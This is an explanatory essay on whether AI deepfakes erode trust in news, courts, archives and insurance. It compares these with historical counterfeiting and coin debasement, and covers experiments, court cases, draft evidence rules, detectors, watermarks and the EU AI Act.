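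The excuse failed in three of the four tests against video. It worked in November 2022, when the politician blamed his opponents, but the gain was only 0.14 standard deviations. By then, just 8 percent of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22 percent in February 2021. The later success fits Chesney and Citron's prediction, but an election had also just taken place, which may have made people more loyal to their parties.

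The wording of the video tests may also have made them harder for the politician, because he had to claim that somebody had made a deepfake, whereas he could dismiss a written report just by denying that it was true.

Another experiment, using only written reports, compared a false claim of misinformation with an apology and a plain denial. The false claim won 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology, but only 0.06 more than the denial, which could be due to chance. This is a problem for the idea that fakes create the dividend, because politicians have always been able to deny things. Schiff and colleagues suggest that plain denials may also work better now that people expect fakes, but they could not test that.

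The false claims did not lower trust in the media compared with silence, whether people had read about the scandal or seen it on video. Trust was lower after a false claim than after an apology, but the apology may have raised it by confirming that the media had reported the story correctly. No participant heard the same politician call stories fake month after month, so repeated claims could still affect trust.

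Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, thought it was too early to conclude that the excuse fails against video. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, genuine footage of one of two American politicians slurring a speech, and asked them to imagine finding it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read an invented statement that either apologised or called the video a deepfake.

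The politicians who called the video a deepfake scored 4.4 and 4.1 out of 7 for leadership ability, while those who apologised scored 3.0. Participants who read the deepfake claim were also more likely to think the video was manipulated. But according to the researchers' analysis, that belief explained only about a sixth of the difference in leadership scores. Most of the gap may therefore come from the damage apologising does, since it admits misconduct. Nobody tested silence or a plain denial.

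Even participants who read the politician's apology were unsure whether one of the genuine videos had been manipulated. They rated it 4.1 on a scale from 1 (not manipulated) to 7 (manipulated), where 4 meant undecided. The question may have made them suspicious, because it came just after a definition of deepfakes. As in the American experiments, the false claim had no effect on trust in the media. People who thought the video was fake trusted the media less, but they may already have distrusted it more than others did before they saw the video.

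### When warnings do the damage

People hear about fakes far more often than they knowingly see them, so warnings could spread distrust that the fakes alone would not. Researchers tested this with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, using imitation social media posts that contained fact-checks, advice on spotting misinformation or news reports about the problem. Participants then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims, and the researchers compared their ratings with a control group's.

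Most of the posts made Americans and Poles less likely to believe false claims, but many also made them less likely to believe true ones. In the United States, a fact-check that named the person or outlet responsible for a falsehood lowered the rating of false claims by 0.35 points and of true claims by 0.11. A news report that warned about misinformation without explaining how common it was lowered the rating of false claims by 0.14 points and of true claims by 0.13. The fact-check made people better at telling true claims from false ones, whereas the news report increased their scepticism of both almost equally.

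The researchers had also written new versions of each kind of post to try to avoid this side effect. The new versions, one of which carried the message that people encounter little misinformation, did no better. In Hong Kong, none of the posts had a clear effect. Most of the posts did not change general trust in journalists, scientists or other institutions in any of the three places. When the researchers questioned the Americans again a week later, the effects on belief in both true and false claims had disappeared.

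The value of such a warning depends on how many falsehoods people see. Suppose a reader sees 95 true stories and 5 false ones. If a warning leads her to reject one more false story but also two more true ones, she makes more mistakes than before.

This is one reason why some researchers think the alarm about misinformation is exaggerated. *Echoes of Doubt*, an article about teaching people to recognise AI disinformation, cites a 2022 paper by Alberto Acerbi, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, which found that people come across misinformation online less often than is commonly assumed. Public concern about it is still fairly high. If most people see few falsehoods, a large increase in fakes may change little of what they read, but a front-page warning about fakes can reach far more people.

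Journalists sometimes add to the alarm. Chadwick complained that the *Washington Post* headline on his article about the Obama experiment "somewhat misrepresents our findings".

The argument is strongest for the average reader over an ordinary week. It is weaker for events such as a bombing or the last days of an election, when one fake may reach millions of people before anyone checks it. The 2022 paper also came out before anyone could make convincing videos from a written description, so its estimate of exposure may be too low for today's video feeds.

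### A quiz for newspaper readers

The economist Filipe Campante suspected that people would value trustworthiness more if it became scarce, according to beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*. He tested the idea with two other academics and Felix Hagemeister, a data scientist at the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected Munich daily. The fullest account of the experiment is *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, a presentation by Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026).

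In February and March 2025, 17,199 of the newspaper's readers, about 94 percent of them subscribers, took one of two randomly assigned quizzes. One quiz showed three pairs of pictures and asked which picture in each pair came from AI. Readers could answer left, right, both or neither. They were correct 28 percent of the time, hardly better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. The control group's quiz showed only real pictures and asked in which countries they were taken. Those readers were correct 88 percent of the time.

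The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations, although most readers were already very concerned. It also lowered trust in every outlet the researchers asked about.

| Outlet | Trust in the control group (out of 3) | Fall after the AI quiz | Fall as a share of the control group's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Süddeutsche Zeitung* | 2.91 | 0.02 | 0.7% |
| ARD and ZDF (public broadcasters) | 2.80 | 0.02 | 0.8% |
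| *Bild* (tabloid) | 0.82 | 0.05 | 6% |
| Instagram | 0.76 | 0.05 | 6% |
| TikTok | 0.26 | 0.02 | 8% |
| X | 0.25 | 0.03 | 12% |

The falls in trust were all small, and no outlet gained trust at the others' expense. Across all six outlets, trust fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, as Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) reported in an earlier paper with the same title. Trust in the newspaper and the public broadcasters fell by less than 1 percent, but trust in X, which was already low, fell by an eighth.

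The researchers could track about 6,000 of these readers afterwards. In the first three days, those who took the AI quiz visited the newspaper's pages about 2.5 percent more often than the control group. They mostly read more about politics and the economy, and no more about sport. The difference then shrank, and from the sixth day it was small enough to be due to chance.

The quiz's effect on subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, about 3 percent of those who had taken the AI quiz had cancelled, compared with about 4 percent of the control group. With some 3,000 subscribers in each group, the difference was roughly 37 people. The researchers estimate that keeping subscribers at this higher rate would bring the newspaper 456,000 euros a year. The quiz did not change how much readers said they were willing to pay.

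People can trust a newspaper less and use it more if AI reduces the accuracy of its competitors by a larger amount. Suppose AI raises the share of false stories from 2 to 3 percent in a newspaper and from 10 to 30 percent on a social media feed. A reader then has reason to trust the newspaper a little less, but more reason than before to choose it over the feed. Campante and colleagues explain their results with a model of this kind, in which AI makes every outlet less accurate but harms trustworthy ones less.

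People did something similar when they distrusted paper money or bankers' promises and wanted good coin instead, as in Amsterdam in 1763. But a newspaper can print a fake picture by mistake, while doubtful paper gave people no reason to doubt the silver in a coin. Newspapers also have an advantage over silver, because one person can read the news without leaving less for anyone else, while people who hoarded coins left their neighbours with fewer to trade with.

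The comparison is weaker for people who don't already trust a source. Nearly all the readers in the experiment subscribed to the newspaper and rated their trust in it close to the maximum. They were like people who already owned silver and decided to keep it. Readers who had seldom visited the newspaper's website did not visit it more after the quiz. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people who get their news from TikTok would switch to a newspaper after learning about AI fakes.

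The newspaper supplied both the AI quiz and the control quiz, so the extra attention alone cannot explain the result. But readers may have stayed because the newspaper had taught them something useful about AI, and they might have reacted differently if they had learned the same thing from a fake that fooled the newspaper.

In February 2026 the researchers surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people and found no effect on concern or trust. Nearly everyone in this sample gave the newspaper the top score, so there was little distrust to find. The team had also registered a larger trial, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), with about 150,000 subscribers. One group was emailed an article and quiz about spotting deepfake videos, another was emailed a link to a different story, and a third received no email. Comparing the last two groups would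 show the effect of an email from the newspaper by itself. The July 2026 presentation does not report the trial's outcome.

### Whose word do people doubt?

Many people distrusted the news before AI fakes became convincing. Chadwick and Vaccari wrote in 2020 that trust in news was declining across the world and that people trusted news on social media less than news from other channels. In the control groups of Schiff and colleagues, the share of Americans who said they trusted the media was 28 percent in February 2021, 33 percent that spring, and 23 percent in November 2022. The two 2021 samples differ by five points even though the researchers recruited both through the same survey company within a few months, so small changes mean little. Even a clear fall after 2022 would not show that AI had reduced trust, because political conflict and many other things also affect it.

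In the experiments, fakes seem to make people slightly more cautious in general and more reliant on sources they already trust. There is little evidence from these experiments that fakes make people distrust everything. Relying more on trusted sources can still harm public debate if people on opposite sides trust different ones.

*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) gives an example from the civil war in Sudan. It examines comments on a Twitter post containing a recording that investigators had found to be AI-generated. Commenters generally distrusted the post, but only 10.3 percent of the comments mentioned AI. A larger share, 37 percent, expressed distrust of the source, for example by accusing the poster of supporting the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting the army. Another 15.1 percent simply declared support for the subject of the recording. Some people believed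 the recording was genuine but rejected the post's account of it and reinterpreted it to fit their politics.

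## Does the distrust reach courts, archives and official records?

Participants in those experiments judged each item in a few seconds and lost nothing by being wrong. Courts have more time, and usually an opposing lawyer who is paid to find faults in the evidence. Archives and insurers can ask where a document came from. Fakes on social media should therefore do less harm to the records these institutions use. But fabricated recordings have already reached American courts, and litigants have called other recordings fake without evidence.

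### How a recording becomes evidence

Before jurors in a US federal court can watch a video, the party offering it must authenticate it by showing that it is what the party claims. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find the video genuine. A witness to the event can confirm that the video is accurate, or someone who knows the speaker can identify the voice.

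The threshold for admitting an exhibit is low because the jury, not the judge, normally decides whether it is genuine. A judge who suspects that a video is fake will usually admit it if a reasonable juror could find it genuine, and the other side can then cross-examine the witness or call an expert. Daniel Capra, a Fordham law professor who drafts proposals for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), thinks this standard is too permissive now that anyone can make a convincing fake.

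Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) reprints the abstract of a paper that raises a similar concern. The paper argues that the rules assume judges and jurors can tell genuine from synthetic media well enough for the process to work. The viewers Shykula and colleagues tested could not tell them apart when the clips came from the most convincing generator. Jurors have an advantage over those viewers because they learn where a video came from and hear witnesses questioned about it.

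### Fabricated exhibits

*Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, was one of the first cases in which a court caught a litigant presenting a deepfake as genuine evidence. The plaintiffs submitted videos of a witness named Geri Haas. Judge Victoria Kolakowski compared two of them with a third that seemed to show the real woman. The voice in the two suspect videos was monotone, the mouth did not match the words and the footage looped. EDRM, a legal technology organisation, reports that she became more suspicious at a hearing in June 2025, when the plaintiff Maridol Mendones said that some witnesses in the suspect exhibits were dead or unreachable.

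One video's metadata listed an iPhone 6 Plus as the camera. Mendones tried to blame Haas for the video, but her explanation depended on Apple's AI features, which require an iPhone 15 Pro or newer, according to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025). That September, Kolakowski dismissed the whole lawsuit as a sanction. She still suspected other exhibits but wrote that the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them.

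Capra calls this one of the worst deepfakes ever made. The case is therefore good evidence that a careful judge can catch a crude fake, but only weak evidence that judges can catch better ones. The penalty may still deter litigants, who now risk losing the entire case if they submit a fake.

In Texas, an informant gave federal authorities false audiovisual evidence that led to the indictment of an innocent person. The government later dropped the case without explanation, and the details came out only at the informant's sentencing in January 2026. Nobody has shown that he used AI. Federal grand juries hear only the prosecution's side, so the accused could not challenge the evidence before the indictment.

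Judge Scott Schlegel of Louisiana worries about a similar gap in emergency restraining orders, which judges often grant before hearing from the other side. He told NBC News that his wife could use cheap software to fake a threatening message in his voice and take it to any courthouse, and that the judge would sign the order.

### Calling a recording fake

People who dislike what a recording shows have also begun to tell courts that it is a deepfake. The committee's papers describe four such cases from 2026.

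| Case | Recording | Reason for calling it fake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeMissie v. Ford* (Nevada) | Casino surveillance and police body-camera footage | A 2.44-second jolt, and words the plaintiff denied saying | The judge watched the footage and rejected the claim |
| *State v. Amyda* (Iowa) | Video of alleged sexual abuse | No evidence | An appeals court upheld its use at trial |
| *United States v. Martinez* (California) | Wiretap recordings | The defendant's assertion | The judge refused an inspection of the equipment but let him argue the point to the jury |
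| *Burnley v. Valentin* (Virginia) | Telephone call | The defendant's denial | The judge found it authentic after a witness identified the voice |

None of these litigants got the recording excluded, but rebutting their claims took work. In the Nevada case, the casino company submitted a forensic analyst's report and the police submitted a sworn declaration. In Iowa, the defendant still told the jury, without evidence, that the video was fake. The Virginia ruling is the least reassuring, because a good voice clone can fool people who know the speaker.

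Courts can stop lawyers from exploiting a general fear of fakes. The liar's dividend in politics relies on the same fear, but politicians speaking on television face no such restriction. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let a defendant demonstrate how easy it is to fake a text message, because he had not connected the demonstration to the messages in his case. In 2021 a federal court in New York overturned a judgment after the defence lawyer had called the plaintiff's videos "manufactured" without basis.

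Canadian judges have received similar advice. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) explains that judges should not accept a claim of fakery just because the technology exists, or dismiss it without considering the other evidence. In *R. v. Medow*, an Ontario court acknowledged that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (Mach, 2026) reports that Canadian litigators expect both more fakes and more false accusations of fakery.

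### How common are these disputes?

In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US courts, surveyed federal trial judges. Of the 931 who replied, 15 said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. Ten had seen one challenge, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a total of 24 to 28 challenges in 2024 and 2025.

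Some of these may not have involved AI. The researchers could trace only four of the cases, and one of those was an argument about a zoomed-in clip. But only 45 percent of the judges surveyed replied, and a survey of challenges misses any fake that nobody questioned.

The survey did not cover state courts, which handle most family disputes. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) cites a Virginia state judge who called family cases a hotbed for fabricated images. Erica Yew, a California judge, thinks fakes are more common than publicly reported, but she knows of no central register where courts could record them.

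### Two draft rules

The Advisory Committee has been working on two changes to the federal rules. One, draft Rule 707, covers conclusions that a machine reaches, such as a program's analysis of whether two works in a copyright case are substantially similar. According to Law360, a legal news service, such a conclusion would have to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony if a party offered it without an expert witness.

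Nicole Owens, who heads the federal defenders' office in Idaho, supports proposed Rule of Evidence 707 because without it, courts can admit a machine's conclusion without the scrutiny they would give a human expert's. The Justice Department thinks the existing rules are adequate. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that the wording would let in more unreliable testimony. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided not to recommend the rule yet, according to its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026).

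Draft Rule 901(c) deals with deepfakes in two steps. A party who calls an item an AI fabrication would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. If a judge thought a disputed recording had a 40 percent chance of being genuine, the jury would probably hear it under the present rule. Under the draft, the judge would exclude it once the challenger had produced the required evidence of fabrication.

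Capra's two main reasons for the change are that it would stop people from forcing an expensive inquiry just by saying "deepfake" and that it would keep probable fakes away from jurors. He also points out that rulemaking is slow. Even if the committee had published the draft in May 2026, the rule could not have taken effect before December 2028.

Ed Cheng, a law professor, thinks a new rule is unnecessary. As fakes become common, he argues, jurors will trust recordings less and pay more attention to the witness who presents them. Courts already manage without special rules for eyewitnesses, who are less reliable than most people think. Capra replies that many jurors could be fooled before their expectations adjust. Trusting video less in general also would not help them tell whether a particular recording is genuine.

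In *Deepest Fakes*, Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) consider the hardest case, a fake that no technical means can distinguish from a genuine recording. They believe courts could cope even then, because courts have long dealt with lying witnesses and misleading photographs by examining the circumstances. A perfect fake is also a difficulty for Rule 901(c), since it contains no sign of fabrication for the challenger to point out.

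The challenger could still use outside evidence, such as proof that they were somewhere else. Capra has proposed a list of eight kinds of fact that could support a challenge, including a missing original file and gaps in the record of who held it. Brinsa observes that at most two of the eight concern what a person can see or hear in the item.

The committee discussed deepfakes again in Boston on 15 October 2026. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told members she did not expect any future scientific method to detect AI images. The draft remains unapproved, and officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

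### Who has held the record?

If nobody can tell whether a recording is genuine by looking at it, the history of who has held it since it was made (its custody) matters more. In February 2026 New York's highest court reversed a finding of child abuse because of weak custody, although nobody had shown that the evidence was fake.

The evidence in *Matter of M.S. (M.H.)* was three videos that appeared to show a man abusing his partner's 14-year-old daughter. Chief Judge Wilson (2026) explained that FBI agents found the videos about two and a half years after they were recorded, on the computer of a stranger who said he had hacked a security camera. The stranger had cut the clips from a longer recording that nobody recovered. He was facing prosecution himself and never testified.

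An investigator testified that the living room in the videos matched the family's. Wilson answered that deepfakes had made such matches weaker evidence, because forgers often alter footage of real places. Two dissenting judges feared that people could now keep a video out of evidence merely by suggesting that it might be a deepfake. One of them noted that nobody had used the word "deepfake" at the original hearing.

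Capra treats the decision as a sign that courts need guidance on deepfakes. But the majority relied mainly on a 1999 ruling in which the same court rejected a shop's surveillance tape, even though the police got it from the owner two weeks after a robbery. On the majority's reading, the court would have excluded the hacked videos even without any fear of AI.

Lars Daniel, a digital forensics examiner whose article the committee reprinted, prefers to examine the phone or computer that made a file. A genuine photograph is stored among thousands of others, with consistent dates, file names and system records. If a screenshot shows a threatening message but the phone's message database and backups contain no trace of it, somebody probably faked the screenshot. A forger would have to falsify all these records consistently, which is much harder than generating one picture. The method can still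 fail, because a person can photograph an AI image on a screen and produce a new file with a genuine history.

Archives rely on custody too. Anything that entered a secure archive before generative AI existed cannot be an AI fake, however good the generators become. A historical photograph that first appears on an anonymous Facebook page comes with no such assurance. In 2025 the Auschwitz Memorial publicly objected to pages publishing AI-generated pictures of invented victims. Such pictures can mislead the public even if they never enter the memorial's collections.

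Forgers can still get fakes into an archive. Britain's National Archives discovered in the 2000s that someone had planted forged papers about the Second World War in its files. AI could help a forger write such papers, but the forger would still have to physically place them in the files. Digital collections that arrive from now on are more exposed to forgery, because an archive can vouch for a file only from the day the file arrives.

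Using custody as proof that a record is authentic also depends on the keeper's honesty. In the Nevada case, the police and the casino company both vouched for footage that the plaintiff accused them of altering.

### Insurance claims and everyday documents

Insurers receive photographs and documents from people who stand to gain from faking them. Daniel reports that the British claims assessor McLarens saw a 300 percent rise in suspected fake documents in early 2023, and that the insurer Allianz warned of a threefold jump in manipulated material. He adds that some AI-generated pictures of damage have passed an initial review.

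These figures don't measure how common fraud is. A 300 percent rise could take the share of fakes from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000, or from 1 percent to 4 percent. McLarens also counted suspicions, so the number could have risen because staff checked more carefully. Judson's estimate for banknotes is more useful because the Federal Reserve inspects the notes that banks send it whether or not anyone suspects them. An insurer could get a comparable rate by fully investigating a random sample of claims.

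Insurers have a reason to check claims because they lose money on fraudulent ones. If a full investigation costs $200 and catches every fake, it is worthwhile for a $5,000 claim when more than 4 percent of such claims are fraudulent. For a $100,000 claim, the threshold is 0.2 percent. Fakes therefore pass most easily in small claims, much as poor counterfeits do in small denominations.

Some official documents are easier to check because the issuer keeps its own copy. Yew worries about both doctored deeds and fabricated telephone messages. A clerk can compare a deed with the county's land records, but no public office keeps a register of private messages.

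### Does doubt spread between systems?

Cheap AI tools can increase forgery in courts, insurance and news at the same time, even if distrust does not spread from one to another. A rise in fake insurance photographs is therefore not evidence that social media has made insurers distrust photographs. The rate of fakes in each system depends on what forgers can gain, how likely they are to be caught and what consequences they then face.

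The idea that a recording might be a deepfake spreads more easily. Litigants have raised it without evidence, and it appears in the New York court's reasoning. But judges have mostly asked for evidence before acting on this suspicion, so it has had less effect in court than it could have online. The weakest points are proceedings where the judge hears only one side, and private recordings with no independent copy.

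When two bills to allow cameras in federal courtrooms advanced in Congress in June 2026, the federal judiciary's policymaking body cited deepfakes among its objections, according to Law360's *Judiciary Cites AI Deepfakes In Opposing Courtroom Cameras*. It already opposed cameras, so the fear of fakes may have added little to its position. A court that kept its own recording could also use that recording to expose an altered clip.

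## How was trust in money restored, and which remedies carry over?

When forgers copy a government's money, the government has to restore confidence in millions of notes or coins at once, whereas a court examines one exhibit at a time. Governments have recalled the money, helped people detect fakes, punished forgers and set up banks that tested coins for everyone. Some of these remedies work much better for records than others.

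### Calling in the forged notes

In January 1779 Congress recalled the entire 1777 and 1778 issues of Continental notes because forgers had copied them so heavily. Holders could exchange genuine notes for new ones. A recall brings every note to an official who can refuse the fakes. It can also show how common the fakes were, as when France withdrew its royal assignats and Cambon counted the forgeries among them.

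Congress asked for nearly all its notes back in March 1780. A reader's comment below Hatfield's article lists counterfeiting among the reasons, because Washington had told Congress in December that the British had obtained matching paper, but it gives no evidence that this swayed Congress. The dollar kept falling after both recalls, since removing forgeries does not fix an issuer's broken promises. Prussia's return to roughly full-weight coins in 1764 was a sounder remedy, because the new coins contained the silver that the war coins had lacked.

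No single issuer could recall all published records, although a news agency can tell its subscribers to stop using a picture. Recall works better for documents such as land deeds, because the county that registered them could reissue the genuine ones on paper that is harder to forge.

### Detectors on blue paper

Americans also printed "counterfeit detectors", copies of the genuine notes that people could hold beside a doubtful one. PMG, a company that grades paper money for collectors, describes the detectors for the sixty-dollar note of 1778 in *Counterfeit Detection* (2026). The printers used blue paper and left out the signatures and serial number so that nobody could spend the detectors. By comparing a note with a detector, a shopkeeper could see that a common forgery had the letter "i" out of line in two words.

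Somebody added a serial number and signatures to one surviving detector, almost certainly to pass it as money. Detectors also show forgers what to correct, as did the French chief verifier's published list of mistakes. Even so, quickly comparing a note with a detector is a good defence when most forgeries are poor. Judson concludes that Americans today can virtually rule out losses from counterfeit notes with minimal vigilance.

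For video, the nearest counterpart is software that estimates whether a clip came from AI. Such programs score above 97 percent on some older tests, which use clean files. For a more realistic test, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, collected 10,000 clips, including footage of crime, disasters and war. About 70 percent were fake. They compressed each clip between 1 and 20 times to mimic reposting on WhatsApp, TikTok and similar services. Some of the genuine clips had camera faults that look like signs of AI, such as colour fringes or focus that keeps shifting.

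They then ran 18 detectors. The table shows four of them, with results from 225 people who judged 22 of the clips.

| Detector | Fakes caught at its normal setting | Genuine clips accepted at its normal setting | Fakes caught if it may wrongly flag only 1% of genuine clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaveRep | 12% | 99.5% | 14% |
| Skyra-RL | 28% | 98% | 11% |
| D3 | 74% | 56% | 1% |
| FIRE | 100% | 0% | 1% |
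| People | 45% | 67% | no figure |

WaveRep's 14 percent was the best result in the last column. Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 clips, 100 of them fake, and runs WaveRep at that setting. WaveRep flags 14 fakes and 9 genuine clips. The remaining 86 fakes and 891 genuine clips pass, so a clip that passes has a 91 percent chance of being genuine, up from 90 percent before the test. D3 at its normal setting would raise that chance to 95 percent, but the newsroom would have to reject about 395 genuine clips.

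Liu and colleagues traced the failures to two causes. First, reposting destroys the faint traces that some detectors rely on. On uncompressed clips, WaveRep ranked a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine clip 93 percent of the time, but after five rounds of compression it did barely better than chance. Second, detectors do worse on generators and subjects that are new to them, which lowered Skyra-RL's score from 74 to 63 percent even before any compression. All 18 detectors are research programs that anyone can download, so commercial ones may do better.

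Two other tests give similar results. Shykula and colleagues ran nine detectors on their clips of people speaking in public. One detector had scored 94 percent on older deepfakes by the same kind of ranking, but it scored 50 percent on the new clips, which is no better than chance. The best detector scored 70 percent on the new clips. *RA-Bench*, the test in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), uses fakes that AI generated from the opening frame of a real video. No type of detector in that study could reliably identify realistic fakes.

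A banknote's design stays the same for years, so people can learn it. Video generators change every few months, and a detector trained on the faults of older fakes may miss newer ones. Detectors therefore carry over badly as a general test for video, though they may still catch crude fakes or help an investigator who has the original file.

### Marks on the fakes

Dennett wanted AI companies to put hidden marks in their output, like those in modern banknotes. Google DeepMind's SynthID comes close to this. One program adds an invisible signal to a finished AI picture, and a matching program later looks for it (*SynthID-Image*, 2025). Google's partners in spreading the system include Apple, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the voice company ElevenLabs (Massin, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, 2026).

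Watermarks work differently for AI-generated pictures than for banknotes. Central banks watermark genuine notes, so a forger has to add a watermark, and a note without one can be rejected as counterfeit. AI companies watermark the synthetic pictures, so someone who wants to deceive has to remove the watermark or use a generator that never adds one. A missing watermark is therefore little evidence that a photograph is real.

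Suppose 80 percent of fakes come from generators that add a mark, and the mark survives in 90 percent of those. Then 72 percent of fakes have a readable mark and 28 percent do not. If no genuine picture has a mark, a genuine picture is 3.6 times as likely as a fake to lack a readable one. That likelihood ratio is better than the 1.15 from a WaveRep pass. But the 80 percent is an average over everyone who makes AI pictures, most of whom are not trying to deceive anyone. A propaganda agency can choose a generator that adds no mark, and for its fakes the ratio would be close to 1.

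Marks can also be removed. *Beyond Generation* (2026) cites research in which ordinary edits to an image weakened SynthID's signal, and other research in which attackers targeted invisible watermarks by regenerating the picture. However, *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) found that removal leaves traces of its own. The researchers tested six removal methods and trained a separate detector for each. Every detector recognised at least 99 percent of the altered pictures while wrongly flagging about 1 percent of clean ones. A single detector for all six methods caught almost 98 percent of the altered pictures.

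This helps investigators, since a person who removes a mark from a picture wants it to look as if it never had one. But each detector was trained on the removal method it was meant to detect, so it might miss a new one. Reposting may also blur these traces, as it blurred those in the video tests.

Most people cannot check for a hidden watermark themselves. Ball (2026) notes in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that someone who receives a marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. A shopkeeper could hold a note up to the light, but a viewer needs an app or platform to read the watermark and show the result.

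### Hanging forgers and fining companies

Anyone convicted of making or passing false Continental notes faced death. In 1780 Congress also offered 2,000 dollars in Continental notes to anyone who caught a counterfeiter and secured a conviction. Hatfield values the reward at about ten silver dollars. At the exchange rate in a Philadelphia merchant's accounts that March, it would have been worth 34 silver dollars, still a modest reward for helping to convict someone of a capital crime.

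The Americans mostly caught couriers, since the forgers worked behind British lines. In 1778 they charged a likely forger, James Smither, with treason. Smither was a Philadelphia engraver who had worked on Congress's printing plates. He fled to New York, but came home after the war and resumed his trade. Also in 1778, the writer Thomas Paine suggested demanding that General Howe hand over suspects like Smither. If Howe protected them, Paine wanted Congress to treat the forgery as Howe's own crime.

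Governments have the same difficulty punishing foreign makers of AI fakes. The European Union's main law on the subject, Article 50 of its AI Act, therefore works mostly through the companies that supply the tools. It took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies must mark their systems' synthetic images, audio, video and text in a form that software can detect. Organisations and professionals who use AI to make deepfakes must label them visibly. They must also label AI text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it or an editor controls it.

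Systems already on sale before August had until 2 December 2026 to begin marking their output, so the whole article now applies. A company that doesn't comply faces a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). For small companies the limit is the lower of the two, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). A separate ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent began on 2 December, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of turnover.

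Enforcement of the EU's labelling rules for AI content has barely begun. Officials are still drafting common technical standards for marking and detection, according to 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report says Poland's enforcement office, which opened on 28 October, was the first national one in the EU to be fully set up.

Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to comply. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. But Shykula and colleagues tested seven video generators from six companies, and only one of those companies, Google, appears on the list of signatories published by the European Commission, the EU's executive. The other five must still mark output that people use in the EU and show in some other way that they comply.

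The law also has a large exemption for personal use. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that a private person who makes a deepfake and posts it on social media has no duty to label it. An operator in Moscow is not exempt but has little reason to obey. Article 50 should therefore reduce unlabelled fakes from ordinary businesses, much as stricter control of paper mills would have hindered casual forgers, but it is unlikely to stop a hostile government.

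Massin, who represents Google in Brussels, warns that people may find it harder to understand what they see if overlapping labels and legal notices fill the internet. Google has an interest in lighter rules, but the concern is reasonable. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, labelling AI videos also did not stop people from doubting genuine ones afterwards.

### The crisis of 1619 to 1623

In seventeenth-century Germany, the rulers who should have punished bad coinage were producing it. An imperial ordinance of 1559 had limited the number of mints and set the silver content of every coin, down to the smallest. Inspectors tested coins on regular "probation days", and altering a coin carried the death penalty. But a small coin costs almost as much to strike as a large one, so official mints lost money on small change and stopped making it. Unauthorised mints supplied poorer coins instead.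 These mints' demand for silver raised its price, and official mints began to cut the silver in their own coins.

When the Thirty Years War began in 1618, princes needed money for their armies. The ordinance allowed mints to make 9.5 Gulden from a Mark of silver, but Schnabel and Shin report that they were making 46 by 1621. In 1622, a group of investors that included the general Albrecht von Wallenstein leased all the mints of Bohemia, Moravia and Lower Austria from the emperor. Their contract set the standard at 79 Gulden per Mark, an eighth of the old silver content, and they debased the coins even further. The emperor received 6 million Gulden for the lease, six times his previous income from Bohemia.

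Agents travelled around buying good old coins with bad new ones and taking them to be melted. A prince who kept his coins pure would lose them across the border, so he had a reason to debase them too, even if he did not need the revenue. At first the extra money produced a boom. Then prices soared and copper became so scarce that people took their pots and pans to the mints. Rioters in Erfurt, Halberstadt and Kassel often attacked money changers instead of the rulers who had ordered the debasement. Once people refused to take the coins, debasement brought in no revenue, and one mint after another closed.

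### One test for many payments

Before 1609, some Amsterdam merchants avoided bad coins by leaving good ones with cashiers and transferring claims on the deposits to pay one another. The authorities banned this because they feared it would take the good coins out of circulation. In 1609 the merchants persuaded the city to set up a public bank that offered much the same service. Hamburg copied it in 1619.

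When a merchant brought coins to the Bank of Amsterdam, the bank tested their weight and purity. It turned away coins that fell short and credited the rest to his account in "bank money", a unit that existed only in its books. To pay a supplier, he told the bank to move the sum to the supplier's account, and the coins stayed in the vault. The surest test melted the coin, so traders couldn't use that test in a market. But the bank had to test each coin only once, however many payments the coin later backed, so even a thorough test cost little per payment.

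The city guaranteed the bank, and merchants oversaw it. The law required people to settle large bills of exchange in bank money, so every important merchant had to open an account. According to Adam Smith, bank money was typically worth about 5 percent more than the same sum in ordinary coins in Amsterdam, and 14 percent more in Hamburg.

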